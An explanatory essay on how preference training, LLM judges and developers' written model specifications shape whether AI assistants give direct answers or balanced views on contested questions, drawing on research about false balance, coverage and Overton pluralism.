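# Direct answers to questions that have many reasonable answers

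## The problem, and how preference training works

People often ask an AI assistant for a single answer to a question that has several reasonable ones. The assistant may pick one, decline to pick, or lay out the alternatives, and what it tends to do depends in large part on how its developer trained it. One example comes from MultiPref, a 2024 dataset in which people compared pairs of AI replies to the same prompt. For the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", one reply is 356 words long and works through a numbered list of factors, beginning with style. The other is 53 words long and mainly says that the choice depends on personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints extracts from both replies, and neither extract chooses a metal.

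Neither reply gives much help to someone buying a present. The long one gives the buyer a lot to think about and the short one almost nothing, but both leave the buyer to decide, so a short reply isn't necessarily direct. A direct answer gives one answer to the question asked, at the start and in few words, such as "Silver, because it costs less and is easier to match." But many people would choose gold for equally good reasons, and a buyer who reads only "silver" may never consider them.

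The same difficulty arises when more is at stake than a present. "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" is close to a standard question in American opinion polls, whether people favor or oppose increasing taxes on wealthy Americans. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) included it among 20 issues that they picked because the disputes depend on values and not merely on facts. The necklace question and the tax question are both contested questions, meaning that informed people give different answers and can defend them, though the first depends on one person's taste and the second on how a society should share its costs.

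### From lists of pages to single answers

The problem is older than chat assistants. Early web search engines returned a ranked list of pages and left the reader to open some of them, compare, and decide. This was laborious, but it kept the alternatives in view. A search about gold and silver gifts, for example, would probably turn up enthusiasts for each. Search companies then began to put answers above the list. In a talk summarized in *Conversational Search* (Anand, Cavedon and colleagues, 2020), the report of a 2019 research seminar, the Leipzig computer scientist Martin Potthast described a direct answer as a single response to a potentially complex need for information, with no further interaction. Highlighted results and the boxes of definitions and facts at the top of a results page both gave answers of this kind. Voice assistants went further, because they read out one answer without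 the links that a screen can show below it, and usually give no sign that other answers exist.

Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2020) named the resulting trade-off in *The dilemma of the direct answer*. At the seminar, Potthast described it as one between speed and convenience and the risk of error and "a reduced hypothesis space for decision making", meaning that people consider fewer options before they choose. Potthast thought that convenience was apparently winning.

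Better technology helps with only one of these two problems. If an assistant gets the height of a tower wrong, a more accurate assistant solves the problem. But "silver" may be a perfectly good answer to the necklace question and still lead the buyer to overlook gold. Greater accuracy doesn't prevent that, and on contested questions, overlooking other reasonable answers is the more serious problem.

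For a while there was a practical limit to how far direct answers could spread. *Conversations with Search Engines* (2020) observed that full results pages remained the dominant format wherever the user's intent was unclear or no single best answer was obvious. Chat assistants removed that limit, since they write one reply to whatever the user types. Search has been moving the same way. Google's AI Mode splits a request into many related searches, writes a single prose response with links, and accepts follow-up questions (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). It accounted for 6.8% of the searches that the analytics firm Similarweb recorded in October 2026, and the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). That share is still small, but Google is making it easier to move from search results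 to AI conversation (Chow, 2026, *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users*).

Google has also tried to keep the underlying pages easy to reach. Budaraju (2026), in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, announced clearer links and more context about sources in the company's AI answers. These links help only the readers who open them. For everyone else, what the answer includes and leaves out depends on the model that writes it, and so on how the developer trained that model.

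### Why developers train on comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. This teaches it many facts and writing styles. At this stage, it could continue the necklace prompt as a jeweler's advertisement, a magazine column or a forum argument. Developers therefore train it further on example replies that people wrote, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, after which it answers more or less in the style of an assistant.

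*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, explains why developers rarely stop there. Good example replies are expensive, and many of the qualities developers want, such as tone or politeness, do not correspond to any one correct reply that a model could copy. People often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write the ideal one. Ten people asked to write the perfect answer about the necklace would produce ten different texts, after some effort, but each could say within a minute which of two finished replies they liked better.

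Preference training then adjusts the model towards replies that people, or models standing in for people, rate higher. The version that uses human raters is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, a developer collects people's choices between replies, trains a second model to predict those choices, and then trains the assistant to write replies that the second model scores highly.

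MultiPref, a dataset used for preference training, contains 10,461 pairs of replies to 5,323 different prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training with such data. Four people judged each pair: two with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Each rater either declared a tie or chose the better reply and said whether it was clearly or only slightly better. The raters also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. Other datasets use scores instead of choices. In HelpSteer2, raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness.

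Much of this detail is lost before training. Zhang and colleagues note that it is standard to reduce the raters' verdicts to a majority vote, which removes any record that people chose different replies to the same prompt. The procedure that *ResponseRank* follows also discards ties, which make up about a quarter of the individual judgments. A rater who finds both necklace replies equally useless can do little except declare a tie, so under that procedure the complaint has no effect on the model. A vote for the long reply or the short one also can't show that the rater would have preferred "silver", because a comparison ranks only the replies shown.

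A recorded choice also doesn't include the user's reasons. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a 2024 collection of human feedback on models that are now old. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", which was out of date. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second reply, which was correct, longer, and more cautious. Correctness was presumably the reason, but a model trained on this choice has to learn that from other comparisons, in which the same features occur in other combinations.

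### The reward model

The developer then uses these choices to build a reward model, which can score any reply. The developer starts with a pretrained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The resulting model reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score, called the reward, which should be higher for replies that people would prefer. It gives no separate scores for accuracy, length or the number of views the reply mentions, so these matter only to the extent that they affect the reward.

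To learn from choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores with the probability of being chosen. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model gives the 356-word necklace reply a score of 1.5 and the 53-word reply a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and logistic(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the long reply 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other rewards. The model predicts that raters will usually prefer the reply with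 the higher reward, but that reply may still be bad.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the error is 0.31 if the rater picked the long reply and 1.31 if the rater picked the short one. The larger error leads to a larger adjustment.

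Suppose three of four raters choose the long reply. If all four choices go into training, the best prediction is a 75% chance that the long reply is preferred, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1. If only the majority's choice goes in, the data for this pair contains one win for the long reply and no losses. The best prediction is then as close to 100% as the model can get, and widening the gap between the scores always improves the fit. In practice, the gap is limited because the same parameters must also fit thousands of other pairs, but the training data no longer records that one rater in four disagreed.

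### The policy and the drift penalty

Once the reward model is built, the developer uses it to train the assistant, which researchers call a policy because it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The policy writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Proximal Policy Optimization, which Liu and colleagues describe as among the most widely adopted algorithms, limits how much any single update can change the policy. No human rater takes part at this stage, and the method is affordable because the reward model can score millions of replies that nobody has read.

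This is also where it can go wrong. The reward model is an imperfect imitation of the raters. If numbered lists happened to be common among the winning replies in its training data, it might give points for lists as such, and a policy that pursued reward without restraint would soon put everything in a list. To discourage this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. The policy is to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts:

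average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the policy being trained, and π_ref is the reference model, typically the assistant after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the policy behaves exactly like the reference model, and it grows as the policy favors replies that the reference model would rarely write. The number τ (tau) controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

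The same preference among raters can become a tendency or an almost invariable habit in the policy, depending on the weight of the penalty, τ. Suppose that the necklace prompt has only the two possible replies, that the reference model writes each of them half the time, and that the long one scores higher by 1. The policy that maximizes the quantity above multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(reward/τ) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With τ at 1, the long reply rises from 50% to 73%. With τ at 0.5 it reaches 88%, and with τ at 0.1 it exceeds 99.99%. With no penalty, the policy would write the long reply every time.

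The penalty can also keep direct answers rare when the reward model scores them higher. Suppose that the reference model gives a direct answer to the necklace question once in a hundred tries, and that the reward model scores this answer 1 point above all the alternatives. With τ at 1, the best policy still gives the direct answer less than 3% of the time. An assistant may therefore be evasive because its reward model scores evasive replies higher, or because it was evasive before preference training and the penalty kept it that way. These two cases are hard to tell apart from the finished model alone, which is a good reason to compare the model before and after preference training.

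Some developers use Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the recorded comparisons. It keeps the Bradley-Terry rule and the reference model, so most of what is true of training with a reward model is also true of this method.

### LLM judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, and a language model can often do their work. An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares replies according to written instructions. Its standard comes from the prompt and it writes its assessment in text, whereas the usual reward model learns its standard from thousands of recorded choices and returns only a number. Developers use judges to compare finished models and also during training, where a judge's choices can replace those of human raters. Researchers call this second use reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

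Judges work in two main formats, and Zhang and colleagues use both. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two replies and picks a winner or declares a tie. In single scoring, it reads one reply and gives it a mark, for example out of ten. If neither necklace reply is any use to the buyer, a pairwise judge may still pick the long one as the winner, whereas a judge that scores each reply separately can give both a three.

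The wording of the instructions matters at least as much. A judge told to prefer the more thorough reply may pick a different winner from one told to prefer the reply that answers in its first sentence, so a score means little without knowing the instructions behind it. Even with sensible instructions, a judge's verdicts may differ from people's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for serving people with differing values, recommends validating automated judges against human assessments, especially for perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. On the tax question, that means checking the judge's verdicts on the less common arguments for and against as well as the familiar ones.

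## Which questions have many reasonable answers

Someone has to decide that the tax question has more than one reasonable answer before anyone can check whether a reply leaves out a serious argument. The tax question and the necklace question both have more than one, but for different reasons, and the reason affects what a good direct answer looks like. One way to tell such questions apart is to ask what would end the disagreement.

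### Four kinds of question

More information may not settle a disagreement about values. Two people can agree on every fact about euthanasia in the countries that allow it and still disagree about whether it should be legal, because one cares most about a patient's right to decide and the other about protecting people who might feel pressured to die. Whether to raise a tax is a similar question, although part of that dispute is factual, such as how much money a higher rate would raise. A direct reply can still take a side, but it should name the value behind the answer so that readers with other priorities can see why they might answer differently. For example, a reply about legalizing euthanasia could be "Yes, with strict safeguards, if you think a dying patient's own wishes come first."

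The wording also matters, because a bare "yes" to a question of value sounds like a statement of fact. In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) discusses the same problem in schools. A teacher who says "Jesus is the son of God" puts some pressure on pupils to accept the claim, whereas one who says "I believe that Jesus Christ is the son of God" mainly reports a personal belief. Tillson also suggests considering whether a teacher could mark a claim wrong in an exam. A teacher could mark "the sun goes around the earth" wrong, but could not fairly do the same for "blue is nicer than pink".

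The answer to the necklace question depends on the buyer's circumstances. Gold and silver are both reasonable mainly because buyers differ, and the choice may be easy for any one buyer. If the recipient wears only gold, even someone who loves silver would recommend gold. A good direct reply therefore picks the likelier answer and mentions the fact that would change it, such as "Silver, unless she usually wears gold." This is more useful than either reply in MultiPref because the buyer learns what to check.

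Some questions have several answers only because the wording is ambiguous. "What is the largest US state?" has two, because "largest" can refer to area or population. The best reply is usually to answer both readings, as in "Alaska by area, California by population." When the readings are too many or too different for that, the assistant may do better to ask which one the user meant.

The last kind is a factual question on which the evidence is unsettled, such as when people first reached the Americas. It has one correct answer, regardless of anyone's values or who is asking, but archaeologists disagree about the dating of the oldest sites. A direct reply should give the best estimate and say how firm it is, for example "At least 14,000 years ago, and perhaps more than 20,000, though the older dates are disputed." The hedge is part of a correct answer here because it accurately describes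 the evidence. In the necklace reply, "it depends" helps the buyer only if the assistant adds what it depends on.

Mistaking one kind of question for another produces bad replies, even when every sentence in them is true. If an assistant treats the necklace question as one of value, it may write a balanced essay on gold and silver for a buyer who only needed to look in a jewelry box. If it treats the date when the first Americans arrived as a matter of perspective, it suggests that the date depends on the reader's outlook. If it treats euthanasia as an unsettled factual question, it implies that researchers will eventually find the answer.

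### Two tests for an open question

Deciding whether a question has several reasonable answers is a harder problem. Some people believe that the earth is flat, and an assistant has to treat their disagreement with everyone else differently from the disagreement over taxes. The simplest test is whether people disagree, and its advantage is that a survey can settle most cases.

*Is Climate Change Controversial?*, a paper from 2017, turned the idea into a measurement, which it called contention. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (2017) treats controversy as a property of a question within a particular population: roughly, the chance that two people picked at random hold conflicting views. If everyone holds exactly one view and all the views conflict equally, that chance is

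contention = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

where each p is the share of people who hold one of the k views. With two equal camps, the result is 0.5. If 2% of people think the earth is flat and 98% don't, it is about 0.04. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of the public and 2% of biologists reject evolution. Contention is then 0.42 among the public and 0.04 among biologists, so the same question is controversial or not depending on whom one asks.

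The formula works less well when views overlap or fall on a scale. One of the paper's cases is "The Dress", a 2015 photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. A few people saw both, and the model had no category for them. Someone who wants a slightly higher tax rate disagrees much less with a supporter of the present rate than with someone who wants to double it, but the formula counts every conflict as equal. The paper suggests replacing the yes-or-no measure of conflict with a number between 0 and 1, though the calculation would still not take evidence into account.

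In a 2008 article about what schools should teach as controversial, the philosopher Michael Hand defended the epistemic criterion, a test that starts from evidence. As Warnick and Smith put it in *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014), a critical reply to Hand, the criterion is that teachers should present a matter as controversial when people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. The number of people who hold each view doesn't matter. Tillson explains that a teacher who follows the criterion teaches what is known to be true as true and corrects what is known to be false. When a claim deserves serious consideration but isn't known to be true or false, the teacher helps pupils understand the arguments without trying to persuade them.

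Hand objected that teachers who stay neutral whenever people disagree imply that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief". Warnick and Smith doubted that pupils would draw this conclusion. A mathematics teacher who sets a problem without giving the answer doesn't lead the class to think there is no answer, because pupils know they are supposed to find it. Tillson accepts this reply, but it seems weaker for an AI assistant. People who ask an assistant whether the earth is flat expect to be told, and if they get two sides instead, they may well conclude that the matter is undecided.

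Hand's other argument is about questions that really are open. He reasoned that if the evidence doesn't settle a question, a teacher can persuade pupils of one answer only by means other than evidence, which amounts to indoctrination unless the pupils regard the teacher as an authority on the subject. Tillson thinks this goes too far, because evidence can make a belief reasonable without making the opposite belief unreasonable, and a teacher can honestly present such evidence. If Tillson is right, an assistant can take a side on euthanasia without manipulating anyone, as long as it gives real reasons.

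Tillson nevertheless thinks that teachers shouldn't try to persuade pupils of one answer when contrary answers are reasonable. Warnick and Smith are more permissive. They recommend what they call soft-directive teaching, in which the teacher endorses a position, gives the reasons, and invites pupils to consider why it might be wrong. Tillson worries that if this endorsement goes on long enough and becomes the center of the lesson, it has much the same effect as teaching the position as true, whatever the teacher intended. Hand's *Revisited* (2026) surveys the objections to the article and still defends the criterion.

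### Hard cases

The two tests give different results for the shape of the earth. Under the disagreement test, it is an open question as long as enough people think the earth is flat. Supporters of the test can set a minimum, say 5% of the population, but any particular figure is hard to justify, and a few popular videos could push a belief above it without any new measurements. Under the epistemic criterion, the question is settled. As Tillson points out, nobody who thinks the earth is closer to flat than round could design a working satellite navigation system.

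False balance means presenting answers as comparably well supported when they aren't, as when a reply gives the flat-earth case as much space and care as the case against it. It is the typical error of the disagreement test. The flat-earth example is fairly harmless because few readers are likely to be convinced, but false balance about evolution or global warming is more serious. A book reviewed in Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* separates these two topics, on which the public is deeply divided but experts largely agree, from topics that divide both groups. The book argues that teachers shouldn't remain neutral when experts agree, but should teach respect for the experts' judgment and for the way they reach it.

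False balance does more harm when the stakes are higher. Tillson reserves the strongest duties for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong or uninformed makes a large difference to someone's life. His main example is that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. He argues that people who know this have a duty to volunteer it, not merely to answer honestly when asked. By the same reasoning, an assistant that presented the link between smoking and cancer as one of two respectable views would do far more damage than one that wrote too much about necklaces.

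The disagreement test can also miss real disputes. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarized by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes disputes that involve strong public feeling from disagreements solely among experts. The question of when people first arrived in the Americas is probably a disagreement among experts, since most people have no view on it. A survey of the general public would find little conflict, so an assistant guided by it could present one disputed date as established.

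School vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schooling, are a difficult case because they raise both factual questions and questions of value. Whether vouchers raise test scores is a factual question, and studies have found both gains and losses. Whether the state should pay for religious schooling is a question of value. The overall question is open under both tests, because people disagree about it and both sides have good reasons, even if some people with strong convictions would deny that there are two sides. But supporters and opponents of vouchers may each defend a reasonable conclusion with a false figure. An assistant that repeats both figures to be fair creates false balance, even though the overall question is open. It makes more sense to apply the epistemic criterion to each claim separately, so that the reply is plain about the facts and leaves room for disagreement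 about the policy.

"Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" has one reasonable answer by both tests, because practically nobody wants to ban tall people from sports and there is no good argument for doing so. But it is worded like a political controversy, since many real disputes are about whether some group should be allowed to do something. A model that has learned to answer questions of that form with two sides might do the same here. It would have to invent the opposing side, which would lower the reply's validity, the share of its perspectives that people actually hold or can defend.

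A small change makes the question open again under the epistemic criterion. Boxing separates competitors by weight, and someone could reasonably argue that basketball should separate them by height. Few people seem to be arguing about this, so the question would probably still count as closed under the disagreement test. An assistant that used only that test would miss an answer that a thoughtful person might find interesting, only because people haven't started debating it.

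The typical error with the epistemic criterion is to suppress a live minority view. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. Someone who applied the criterion in 1940 by consulting leading geologists could easily have concluded that continental drift was contrary to reason. Applied correctly, the criterion would have counted the question as open, since Wegener had serious evidence. But people have to rely on somebody's judgment about what reason allows, and on most subjects teachers and AI models get that judgment from experts.

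Tillson makes a similar point about Darwin, whose theory may have divided scientists at first even though he was right. Tillson takes such cases as a reason why teachers should present a claim as true only when experts agree on it, especially because teachers mostly pass on what others have found. This rule protects pupils from a teacher who treats a question as settled out of personal conviction, but it doesn't help when the experts agree and are wrong, as most geologists were about continental drift.

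The definition of a contested question avoids some of these errors by using both tests, requiring actual disagreement among informed people and defensible reasons on each side. The flat earth fails because its defenders have no adequate reasons, and the ban on tall athletes fails because it has no real defenders. Taxes, euthanasia and vouchers all pass. However, the definition excludes defensible views that nobody has yet put forward, such as height classes in basketball. It also depends on good judgment about who counts as informed.

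### Who draws the line

A teacher who wrongly treats a question as settled misleads one class, and a colleague may correct the mistake the following year. The developer of an AI assistant makes the same decision for far more people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, refers to systems that interact with hundreds of millions of users. If the developer wrongly treats a question as settled, all of these users may get the same direct answer, with no sign that informed people disagree. Treating a settled question as open is easier to notice, but a company may find this mistake more tempting, because a balanced answer about evolution is less likely to offend customers who reject it.

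OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't train models to follow or reject instructions according to its own view of what is good for society. Doing so would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The document also argues that greater intelligence won't remove the problem, since intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. But if a model is to answer plainly wherever there is no valid opposing view, someone still has to decide which views are valid, or leave the model to work that out from its training.

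One alternative is to let the public decide. OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. But the company still makes the final decision. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the result. Outsiders can read and criticize the rules, which is an advantage over unpublished ones, but they can't tell from a general rule how a model will classify a particular question.

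Giving the public more power would bring back the weaknesses of the disagreement test. Some political philosophers, known as public reason liberals, want to restrict what public schools teach as true to what politically reasonable citizens could accept. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this restriction leads either to absurd results or to exceptions that undermine the principle. If an assistant were used in many countries, a developer that relied on public acceptance would also have to choose which public to consider, because views that are marginal in one country may be common in another. Its model might then treat the same question as open in one country and closed in another.

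### How developers' written rules sort questions

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec used elements of both tests. It asked models to describe significant views in proportion to their acceptance and to the evidence for them, and to answer plainly, without "false neutrality", where there is no valid opposing view. The disagreement test measures acceptance, and Hand's criterion is based on evidence. The two tests give the same result on most questions, but evolution has overwhelming evidence and, in some populations, many opponents. A model that gave acceptance much weight would devote much of its reply to those opponents' views. The ban on false neutrality suggests that evidence should take priority over acceptance in such cases, at least when it is decisive.

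OpenAI also decides how easily a user can change this behavior. The Spec has rules that users can't override and defaults that they can. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's commentary on an earlier version, lists taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion among the user-level rules. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, only an explicit instruction can override a default at that level, whereas hints in the conversation are enough to change style, such as tone. A user who writes "Make the case for taxing the wealthy more" should therefore get one side. A user who has complained about rich people for ten minutes and then asks "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" should still get an objective answer, because they haven't explicitly asked for one side. "Give me a short answer" is harder to interpret, since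 the user may want brevity without wanting only one side.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects this with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users, and notes that OpenAI has asked the public where people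 disagree with the new balance.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He reports that the new version tells the model to cover all its bases if possible when a question is ambiguous, which fits the reply about Alaska and California. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, this matters for sorting questions, because almost any rule gives the right result for taxes and the flat earth. A model needs more guidance on vouchers, where some claims are settled and others aren't.

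A written rule also describes only what the developer wants. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole Spec, its later GPT-5 models complied between roughly 85 and 89 percent of the time, more often than older models. But an overall rate can't show how often a model gives false balance or leaves out a serious view.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on the most heated issues. This reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Because it refers to reasonable, informed people, this standard is closer to Hand's criterion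 than a rule based on general acceptance would be. Mowshowitz more broadly contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's reliance on character and virtue. Relying on character leaves more of the sorting of questions to the model's judgment, which may help with questions that nobody anticipated but makes the result harder to predict.

Both documents treat one-sided direct answers to questions of value as exceptions. Someone who asks either company's model whether euthanasia should be legal should normally get the main positions, and would have to ask explicitly to get only one side. Neither company has a comparable reason to avoid a direct answer about the necklace, because "Silver, unless she usually wears gold" doesn't take a side in a dispute.

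## Hedging, covering several views and taking a side

Checking whether a reply does what its developer wanted requires looking separately at whether it hedges, how many of the reasonable answers it states, and whether it picks one. People easily confuse these because a typical evasive reply hedges, states few of the answers, and doesn't pick one.

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "it depends" or "I'm not sure". A perspective is one distinct answer with its main reason, and coverage is the share of a question's reasonable perspectives that a reply states. Suppose the necklace question has only two reasonable perspectives: silver, because it costs less, and gold, because it doesn't tarnish. Six short replies compare as follows.

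| Form | Reply | Hedges? | Perspectives stated | Picks one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pick | "Silver, because it costs less." | No | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Empty hedge | "It depends on the person." | Yes | 0 of 2 | No |
| List of views | "Buyers split two ways: some choose silver because it costs less, and others choose gold because it doesn't tarnish." | No | 2 of 2 | No |
| Pick and main alternative | "Silver, because it costs less. The main case for gold is that it doesn't tarnish." | No | 2 of 2 | Yes |
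| Clarifying question | "Does she usually wear gold or silver?" | No | 0 of 2 | Not yet |
| Refusal | "I can't choose a gift for someone I don't know." | No | 0 of 2 | No |

"It depends on the person" hedges without covering any views. "Buyers split two ways" covers both views without hedging, because it states what buyers do. A reply can also hedge and cover both views, as in "It depends on your budget: silver costs less, but gold doesn't tarnish." "Probably silver" hedges but still takes a side. So a developer who wanted more direct replies and trained a model to avoid "it depends" might get fewer hedges, but no more replies that take a side and no more information.

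The clarifying question mentions both metals but doesn't cover both views, because it gives no reason to choose either. The buyer's answer may still make the choice easy. The refusal makes no claim about necklaces, so it has nothing to hedge. It is about as useful to the buyer as the empty hedge.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) measured similar distinctions in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*. They asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and used an LLM judge to separate sentences that give an argument from those that commit to a conclusion and those that only organize the text. "There are strong points on both sides" counts as organizing, so it adds nothing to coverage. Within the arguments, the judge also separated hedges such as "might" and "some argue" from the words that state the argument. Arguments made up 63% to 69% of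 each model's words, and sentences that committed to a position made up another 10% to 23%. The models evidently combined argument and commitment fairly often, although these averages don't show how many replies did both.

A reply can also name the relevant factors without stating any perspectives on them. A buyer told to "Consider her style" learns what to think about but not which metal suits any given style. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found a similar gap in book reviews written by models. Sets of these reviews did much better at covering the aspects of a book that human reviewers discussed than at covering the reviewers' perspectives on those aspects. A judge that counts topics would therefore overrate the long necklace reply in MultiPref.

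### Discussing both sides before recommending one

A model can recommend one present and then mention the main alternative, and a medical study suggests that models can do something similar when much more is at stake. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable but incompatible recommendations. In one, the doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. A language model drafted the cases, one physician approved, edited or rejected each draft, and a second physician judged it without seeing the first verdict. The physicians rejected 60 of the 110 candidates.

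Each recommendation promotes some of four values at the expense of others. The values are respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding foreseeable harm, and fairly balancing individual and public goods. For example, holding the psychiatric patient serves the patient's interest and prevents harm, but it overrides the patient's wishes and counts against fairness in the study's scheme. Twelve models answered every case ten times in free text, playing an experienced physician advising a patient. Twenty-five physicians also chose a recommendation in each case.

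To measure coverage, the researchers used a language model to label which values each sentence discussed, leaving out sentences that only repeated the facts of the case. For each reply, they calculated the share of values mentioned on each side and averaged the two shares. Suppose a reply about the psychiatric patient mentions harm, the patient's interest and the patient's wishes, but not fairness. It covers both values in favor of the hold and one of the two against, so its coverage is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The mean across all models was 0.86, so replies usually mentioned most of the values on both sides.

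The models nevertheless gave very consistent advice. In the median model, at least nine of the ten replies made the same recommendation in 82% of cases. The physicians were far more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of their votes. The models had instructions to choose, but when the researchers removed that instruction from ten of them, about 99% of replies still recommended one option.

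Coverage alone can't show whether the two sides received similar attention, so the study also measured emphasis. It used the same formula, but scored each value from 0 to 1 by how much of the reply discusses it, instead of recording only whether the reply mentions it. The mean was 0.61. Chandak and colleagues suggest that models may give more space to the values behind their own recommendation. This is plausible, but the mean can't confirm it, because scores of 0.9 for one side and 0.32 for the other average 0.61, as do scores of 0.61 for both. Comparing the scores for the chosen and rejected sides directly would settle the question.

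The coverage figure also counts sentences by a fairly loose standard. "Her wishes matter, but safety comes first" counts as covering the patient's wishes, even though it gives no reason to respect them. Reviewers checked 1,119 sentences and found about 86% of the labels justified, which supports the labeling, but a label can be justified when a sentence only mentions a consideration without arguing for it.

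A reply that covers both sides helps the individual patient see which values are in conflict. Across many patients, the recommendation may matter more, because different doctors would probably give different advice on the psychiatric case, while a single model would give nearly every patient the same advice, however thoroughly it discussed the alternative.

### Emphasis within a reply

Different measures of emphasis can give different results. The answer "Silver, because it costs less. The main case for gold is that it doesn't tarnish" recommends silver and mentions it first, but ten of its fifteen words are about gold. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan therefore report space, position and dismissal separately instead of combining them into one score.

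Whether a reply dismisses an argument matters most when measuring coverage. Their judge marked each argument as asserted, dismissed or absent, and only asserted arguments counted as covered. In one reply about capital punishment, the model Grok 4 raised two arguments for abolition and rejected both. Counting mentions would credit the reply with covering the case for abolition, but their method doesn't.

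They also classified the two sides of most questions as socially libertarian or authoritarian, or as economically left or right. Every model gave more space to libertarian and left-wing arguments, even after allowing for small differences in the number of arguments available on each side. Replies to social questions dismissed their opening argument 9.6% of the time when it was authoritarian and 2.0% of the time when it was libertarian. A reply can include both sides and still favor one. However, the study didn't assess which arguments were sound, and an argument that rests on a false figure deserves less space. The economic result is also less certain because only nine questions had an economic side.

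### Overton pluralism

If a reply should include other views, someone has to decide which ones and how many. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed an ambitious standard called Overton pluralism, under which a reply presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time.

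They distinguish this from two other ways a model can reflect disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the present rules. An Overton-pluralistic reply gives all three positions. A steerable model answers according to the priority the user specifies, such as access for people with limited mobility. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as residents do, so half of its users would read the case for broad expansion. That may be useful for simulating a survey, but each user would see only one of the three positions.

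Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Either condition is enough, whereas a contested question has to pass both the epistemic criterion and the disagreement test. Their definition therefore includes defensible answers that few people have considered, such as height classes in basketball. It also includes popular answers with poor evidence. If 30% of a population rejects evolution, that is arguably a significant swath. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add further restrictions, and they acknowledge that a badly drawn window of reasonable answers can produce false balance. They suggest stating how well supported each answer is as one remedy.

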